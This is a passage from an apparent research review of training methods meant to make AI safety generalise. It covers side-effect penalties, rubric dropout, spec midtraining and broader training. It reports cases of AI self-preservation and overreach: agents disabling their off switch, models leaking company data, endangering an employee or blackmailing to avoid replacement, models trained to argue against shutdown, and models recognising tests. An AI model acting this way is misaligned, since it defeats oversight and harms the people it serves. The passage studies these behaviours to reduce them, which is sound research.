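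Krakovna and colleagues found that, with the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled their off switch, while agents penalized for any change left it alone. The baseline included being shut down, so staying on counted as a gain, which the losses-only penalty didn't cover. However, penalizing gains can also discourage changes that people want.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, explain why keeping options open makes sense when an objective is incomplete. They describe a game in which an agent acts before it knows its true objective, then learns it from a person. If the person has a fixed probability p of revealing the objective at each step, the best policy until then maximises

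R′(s) = (1 − p) × E[R(s)] + p × E[V(s)]

with a somewhat shorter planning horizon. E[R(s)] is the reward for state s, averaged over the possible objectives. E[V(s)] is the average amount the agent could earn from s onwards once it knew which objective was right.

Suppose one state offers an average reward of 1 and a future value of 4, and another offers 0.8 and 6. If p = 0.01, the first is better, at 1.03 against 0.85. If p = 0.2, the second is better, at 1.84 against 1.60. Flexibility is more valuable when a correction is likely to come sooner. This is a rationale for penalties like attainable utility preservation, although Turner and colleagues did not derive its exact formula from the game. They also warn that an agent that maximises its own future options might resist being corrected.

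They tested the method in two small gridworlds and revealed the true objective at step 10 of 20. In one, the agent risked pushing a box into a corner, and in the other, it risked bumping into a person walking back and forth. The comparison agent maximised the stated reward without a penalty.

| True objective revealed at step 10 | Box world | Person world |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal without the side effect | 472 points better | 495 points better |
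| The exact opposite | 2 points worse | 20 points worse |
| 1,000 random objectives | Better on 78% | Better on 49% |

The agent avoided the side effect in both worlds and could still pursue the opposite objective almost as well as the comparison agent. With random objectives, it had a clear advantage in the box world but did better only about half the time in the person world. Turner and colleagues are unsure why the two worlds differ. The result suggests that keeping options open in general is partly separate from avoiding a particular harm.

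A penalty that is too large could also make an agent as idle as those that Li and Shi trained on penalties alone, because doing nothing is the surest way to avoid side effects.

### What each approach must know in advance

| Approach | What developers must supply | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| More constraints, with gradient shaping or Objective Suppression | A cost that detects each violation | Any harm without a cost |
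| Constraint inference | The task rewards, experts who avoid the harm when it would pay, and candidates that can express it | Harms that were never profitable in the demonstrated tasks |
| Constraints in text | An interpreter trained on that kind of rule, and a person who states it | Kinds of rule that the interpreter has not learned |
| Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation | A description of the world that records the harm, and a suitable baseline | Harms that leave the agent's options much as they were |

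The methods that need the least knowledge of the missing property have had the simplest tests. Krakovna and colleagues' exact measure compares every pair of states and needs a simulator to predict what would happen if the agent did nothing. Neither is practical for an agent on the open internet. Objective Suppression needs an explicit cost function for each harm, but it has run on real vehicles.

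A general penalty could limit the damage while developers look for omissions and update the objective, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend. That plan relies on someone noticing what is missing. For the purchasing agent, omitting a constraint against incomplete reports would be especially troublesome, because a general penalty on side effects would penalize such reports little or not at all, and the reports hide the evidence that would prompt a correction.

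## Which training methods extend safety beyond the trained cases?

Developers can also accept an incomplete list of safety properties and change how a model learns from it, hoping that good behaviour will extend beyond the training examples. They can vary the reward so that the model can't rely on any single criterion, or teach it the reasons for its rules, often by training it on documents before any examples.

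### Rewarding a different part of the rubric at each step

A policy trained on a fixed rubric can keep raising its score while its answers get worse. *Rubric Dropout* tries to prevent this by changing which criteria count:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to a prompt.
2. A program removes a random share of that prompt's criteria, typically 30% or 50%, but always keeps at least three.
3. A judge model's verdicts on the remaining criteria determine the reward for all 16 answers.
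4. The algorithm makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely.
5. At the next training step, the program makes a new random selection.

The algorithm compares the answers to a prompt with each other, so they must all be graded on the same criteria. Otherwise, an answer could score higher just because its criteria were easier.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then graded answers to outside test questions, whose rubrics shared no criteria with the training rubrics. The table shows the average scores Claude gave late in training.

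| Model size | Medicine, full rubric | Medicine, half removed | Science, full rubric | Science, half removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 37.8 |

Dropout mainly slows the decline. In medicine, it barely changed the 8-billion-parameter model's peak score, which was 31.2 without dropout and 31.5 with it. In science, the same model fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with it. Stopping at the peak would have preserved more quality than dropout did, but finding the peak requires the stronger judge, which costs about 20 times as much to run.

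The medical gains are also uncertain. Most results come from one training run, but the researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter medical model twice with half the criteria removed. The first run scored 26.2, as in the table. The second scored 23.1, slightly below the model trained on the full rubric.

A variant called block dropout removes similarly worded criteria together. If two criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, both disappear in only 25% of steps, so the policy can usually still earn points for that requirement. With block dropout, both disappear in 50% of steps. The paper reports that block dropout beat ordinary dropout in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. But the 2.8-point gain is over the weaker of the two ordinary-dropout medical runs. The stronger one scored 26.2, higher than both block-dropout runs (25.9 and 25.1).

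### Can dropout help with a property in no rubric?

The paper's own analysis suggests that any such help would be indirect. Let wₖ be the weight of criterion k, and let δₖ be how much better an answer does on it than the average answer to the same prompt. With the full rubric, the answer's lead is u = Σ wₖ δₖ. If the program removes each criterion with probability f, the lead has

mean = (1 − f) u and variance = f (1 − f) Σ (wₖ δₖ)²

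On average, dropout shrinks every lead by the same factor, which the algorithm largely cancels by rescaling the rewards. But dropout also adds noise, and for leads of the same size, it adds more when the lead comes from fewer criteria. If one answer leads by 6 points on a single criterion and another leads by 1 point on each of six criteria, then with f = 0.5 both leads average 3 points, but the first has a standard deviation of 3 and the second about 1.2. The policy therefore gets a less reliable signal from a trick that satisfies one heavily weighted criterion than from an answer that is better in many ways. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

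A property that no criterion mentions adds nothing to u, whichever criteria dropout leaves in. Dropout could still protect that property by making the model slower to learn a trick that happens to damage it. For example, if a medical model learns to add long lists that contain errors, making those lists less rewarding might also reduce the errors. The experiments don't test this, because the outside tests also score answers against rubrics.

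When the rubric lists a safety property, dropout at f = 0.5 leaves violations of it unpenalised in about half of the training steps. The paper suggests never removing certain essential criteria, but its experiments don't include that version.

### Documents before examples

Examples of good behaviour often fit several different rules. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) address this by telling the model which rule the examples illustrate. A model spec is a developer's description of how a model should behave. After a model has learned from general text, the researchers train it on a large set of synthetic documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it. They then fine-tune it on example conversations.

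In a demonstration of the method, two copies of Llama 3.1-8B were first trained on documents that explained the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, in different ways. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to a belief in affordable goods, and the other's attributed them to pro-American values. Both copies were then trained on identical conversations that expressed these preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

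The documents stated these values, so they might have taught them without help from the cheese examples. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, checked this in an approximate replication with six models. They calculated

(documents and examples − examples only) − (documents only − neither)

where each term is the strength of the value after that training. A positive result means that the documents have a larger effect when the examples follow. Of 12 results, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five showed no clear effect. Three of the models were more pro-American after reading the documents alone than after also seeing the cheese examples. Documents can evidently shift a model's values, but they do not reliably determine what it learns from later examples.

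Li and colleagues also tested safety in scenarios where a model works as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by leaking company data or endangering an employee. The spec covered self-preservation and why good ends don't justify harmful means.

| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor examples | 68% | 54% |
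| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

The examples were short conversations without tools, so the improvement carried over to a very different setting. The documents discussed self-preservation at length, so the property was not new. When Baines and colleagues retested the released models, they measured 3% for Qwen2.5 and 11% for Qwen3 after both stages. For Qwen3, that is only about 3 points better than training on the examples alone.

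Documents help most when examples are scarce. Li and colleagues needed 10 to 60 times fewer examples to reach a similar level of safety when they also trained on documents. With 80,000 examples, however, a Qwen3 model trained only on examples with written reasoning did about as well as one also trained on documents, and both took almost no harmful actions.

The content of the spec also matters. Li and colleagues added either explanations or more detailed sub-rules to five rules, and both reduced harmful actions. Explanations were better at preventing models from reinterpreting a rule to justify harm. In Qwen2.5, such reinterpretation fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with sub-rules. But in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found that models still learned to break their rules when later training rewarded it, and that giving reasons for the rules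 made little difference.

### Rules that the examples left out

Baines and colleagues came closer to testing untrained properties. They invented a charter for assigning crews to trading ships. They trained models first on documents covering all seven clauses that decide assignments, then on examples that could be solved using only five of them. The control models were trained on unrelated text instead of the documents, followed by the same examples.

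| Model | Followed the other two clauses, control | Followed the other two clauses, with documents |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 19% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26% | 37% |

Both models fully learned the five demonstrated clauses, with or without the documents. The documents helped with the other two clauses, but even the better model followed those only about half the time. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents containing worked cases for these two clauses with general descriptions.

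In another experiment, models used some rules less often after training on examples of others. The models were first trained on documents describing eight rules of an invented programming language, "Python 4", and then on examples demonstrating four of them. After 1,024 examples, the largest model's use of the demonstrated rules had risen from 76% to 91%, but its use of the other four had fallen from 75% to 50%. In the smallest model, use of the other four fell from 48% to 9%. The models often worked around the undemonstrated features, perhaps because the examples had taught them to write programs without those features.

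This resembles compensatory failure, but these are before-and-after comparisons, and breaking a coding convention harms nobody. Still, developers who train a model on demonstrations of only part of a spec should check whether it gets worse at following the rest.

A few contradictory examples can also undo much of the documents' effect. After training on examples that fitted both the charter and simple profit-seeking, GLM followed the charter in 90% of cases where the two conflicted. When 2% of the examples favoured profit over the charter, the rate fell to 13%. The two models still endorsed the charter about equally often in conversation, so asking a model about its rules may not reveal such a change.

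Documents gave more protection in Li and colleagues' agentic tests. With 2% of the examples reversed, Qwen2.5 took harmful actions 31% of the time if it had been trained on the documents and 65% of the time if it had not.

### Why OpenAI found so little effect

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a less successful attempt from March 2026. Researchers trained a model the size of OpenAI's o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of fictional news articles, textbook chapters and plot summaries in which an AI considers misbehaving but acts well. They trained a second copy on versions in which the AI misbehaves, and a third on neither. All three then received reasoning training in mathematics, coding and question answering, but no safety training.

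| Test, from nearest to furthest from the documents | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions used to create the scenarios | Good-AI copy best, bad-AI copy worst |
| Multiple-choice questions based on a safety textbook | Smaller differences |
| Seven sets of chat tests | Good-AI and bad-AI copies similar on five, with each better on one |
| Agentic tests of secret rule-breaking and cheating at code | No significant difference on average |

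On the chat tests, both copies that had read scenarios did at least as well as the copy that had read none, even when the AI in the scenarios behaved badly. The researchers have no firm explanation, but they suggest that the documents may simply have drawn the model's attention to safety.

OpenAI's results seem to conflict with those of Li and colleagues, but the two studies gave their models different training after the documents. Li and colleagues followed the documents with examples of the desired behaviour, and found that the two stages together were much more effective than either alone. OpenAI followed them with capability training, to isolate the documents' effect. That effect may have been too weak without examples to reinforce it.

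The later stages also used different methods. Li and colleagues trained their models to imitate good answers, while OpenAI also used reinforcement learning. When Baines and colleagues replaced imitation with reinforcement learning on their shipping tasks, the documents' advantage fell from 34 points to 8 for a model that answered without reasoning first.

But reinforcement learning doesn't always remove the effect. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that the benefits of training on documents about Anthropic's constitution persisted through reinforcement learning. However, that reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents.

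Li and colleagues also wrote their documents about the model's own values and focused on the kind of misbehaviour they would test, while OpenAI used stories about many kinds of AI in many situations. Fiction can still work. Kutasov and colleagues combined constitutional documents with stories that described an AI character's reasons for acting well, and reduced the rate of blackmail in a test from 65% to 19%. The training that followed used only general conversations and tasks, with no examples aimed at blackmail.

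Differences between the tests explain part of the disagreement, since the studies agree best where their tests are most alike. OpenAI's good-AI copy beat its bad-AI copy on only one chat test, a blackmail scenario adapted from the same research as Li and colleagues' agentic tests. The amount of text doesn't explain the disagreement, because OpenAI used about eight times as much as Li and colleagues used in their experiments on data size. To find out which differences matter, researchers could train copies of one model with each combination of documents and later training, then give every copy the same tests.

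### What reasons add, and what later training removes

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, studied imitation learning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Their simplest experiment taught a small model to put its final answers to mathematics questions in a box. They then asked it about other subjects.

| Sentence added to the training answers | Answers boxed outside mathematics |
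|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| A neutral remark that the question is one of many | 62.5% |
| A statement that the model always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |

The statement made the behaviour far more general, but it gives the rule's scope rather than a reason for the rule. The neutral remark, which doesn't mention boxes, produced about three-fifths of that gain, and the researchers can't explain why. Other neutral sentences had smaller effects.

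They also trained models to care about animal welfare and to argue against being shut down. In both cases, training on answers that explained the trait more explicitly produced a stronger trait than training on answers that gave mostly practical reasons. The method can therefore spread bad behaviour as well as good.

Training on another model's answers can also damage capabilities. One of the Qwen3-32B models released by Li and colleagues, trained on examples from Claude without the documents, scored 46% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, while the original model scored about 70%. Some of the drop came from questions where the trained model never gave a final answer.

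The remedy is replay, which mixes in the model's own answers to ordinary questions. De la Fuente and Conmy reproduced the Claude-example training and added 2,956 such answers, about 23% of the data:

| Training of Qwen3-32B | GPQA | Harmful actions in agentic tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 40–46% |
| Claude's examples only | 48% | 2–3% |
| Claude's examples mixed with replay | 69% | 4% |
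| Claude's examples, then replay | 71% | 41% |

Mixing replay data with the safety data preserved both safety and capability, which suggests that the low rate of harmful actions wasn't just due to damage to the model. Training on replay afterwards restored the score on GPQA, a science benchmark, but removed nearly all of the safety improvement. The replay has to be in the model's own style. When Claude wrote the answers to the same ordinary questions, the GPQA score was only 39%.

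In a separate comparison, training on documents first made safety more durable. De la Fuente and Conmy further trained two of Li and colleagues' released models on harmless, unrelated answers. At worst, the model trained only on examples lost 88% of its safety improvement, and the one trained on documents first lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single run. Because safety fell even though the later data was harmless, a property that improves in one stage of training needs to be measured again after the next.

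### Broader training and the value of tests

Another approach is to train on a wider range of situations. Chatbot training rarely covers decisions such as whether to accept being replaced or how to use access to a company's systems. Developers can add such decisions to the training data and vary details that shouldn't matter, so that the model's good behaviour doesn't depend on one setting.

Kutasov and colleagues attribute much of the misbehaviour of Anthropic's Claude 4 models in agentic tests to gaps of this kind, because nearly all of the models' safety training consisted of chats without tools. In an experiment, they kept the users' requests from those chats but added descriptions of tools and more varied instructions. Although the tools were of no use for the requests, models learned to behave well in the agentic tests somewhat faster with these additions.

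The objection is that the most obvious way to broaden training is to add situations like those in the tests, which makes the tests less informative. A model may learn to handle the tested situations, or to recognise a test, without becoming safer elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues found evidence for the first problem when they trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of data:

| Training data | Tokens | Harmful actions in the tests |
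|---|---|---|
| No additional data | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with safe actions | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with better ethical reasoning | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The model trained to give advice had the best overall result in an audit, although it had seen far less training data, and that data was much less like the agentic tests.

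There is also evidence that models recognise tests. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, Anthropic found that the model's internal representations of test-like situations became more prominent during training. When researchers suppressed these representations, harmful behaviour increased in some cases, although the model remained at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models. Sonnet 4.5 was one of two production models that Anthropic had trained on scenarios like its tests. OpenAI states in a post that test awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

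Supporters of broader training can reply that the training doesn't have to resemble the tests to improve behaviour. The advice data support this, since training on them improved behaviour in both the agentic tests and an audit. Supporters can also argue that more varied training would make it harder for a model to treat every unusual decision as a test, but none of these experiments checks that.

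Kutasov and colleagues used the agentic tests to compare many training datasets. Choosing the dataset with the best score makes that score higher than it would be on fresh tests, even if the training data is kept different from the tests. Developers therefore need another set of tests that they don't use to choose training data.

### New prompts, new settings or new properties?

Some methods were tested on cases further from their training than others. Training on documents complicates the comparison because a document can describe a rule even if training never penalises violations of it. Such a rule is untrained by the strict definition, but the model has still read about it.

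| Method | What was new in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Rubric Dropout* | Prompts and the wording of criteria | Up to 7 points better |
| Boxing with a stated rule (de la Fuente and Conmy) | Subject | From 10% to 95% boxed |
| Documents, then examples (Li and colleagues) | Agentic setting | Harmful actions down from 68% to 5% and from 54% to 7% |
| Advice on dilemmas (Kutasov and colleagues) | Agentic setting, with the model itself facing the dilemma | Harmful actions down from 22% to about 1% |
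| Documents, then examples of some clauses (Baines and colleagues) | Clauses described but not needed in the examples | Compliance up from 19% to 53% and from 26% to 37% |
| Fictional scenarios (OpenAI) | Realistic chat and agentic tests of many properties | No consistent advantage for good-AI scenarios |

Models improved most at applying a familiar rule or value in a new setting. They improved less on rules they had only read about, and little on the broadest tests. The studies used different models and measures, so this ordering is only suggestive.

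None of these studies ran the leave-one-out test described earlier on a safety property. To run it with this kind of training, developers would have to remove the held-out property from the documents as well as the examples. For instance, the purchasing agent could be trained on documents that discuss honesty and careful spending but never mention customer data, and the control agent on the same amount of unrelated text.
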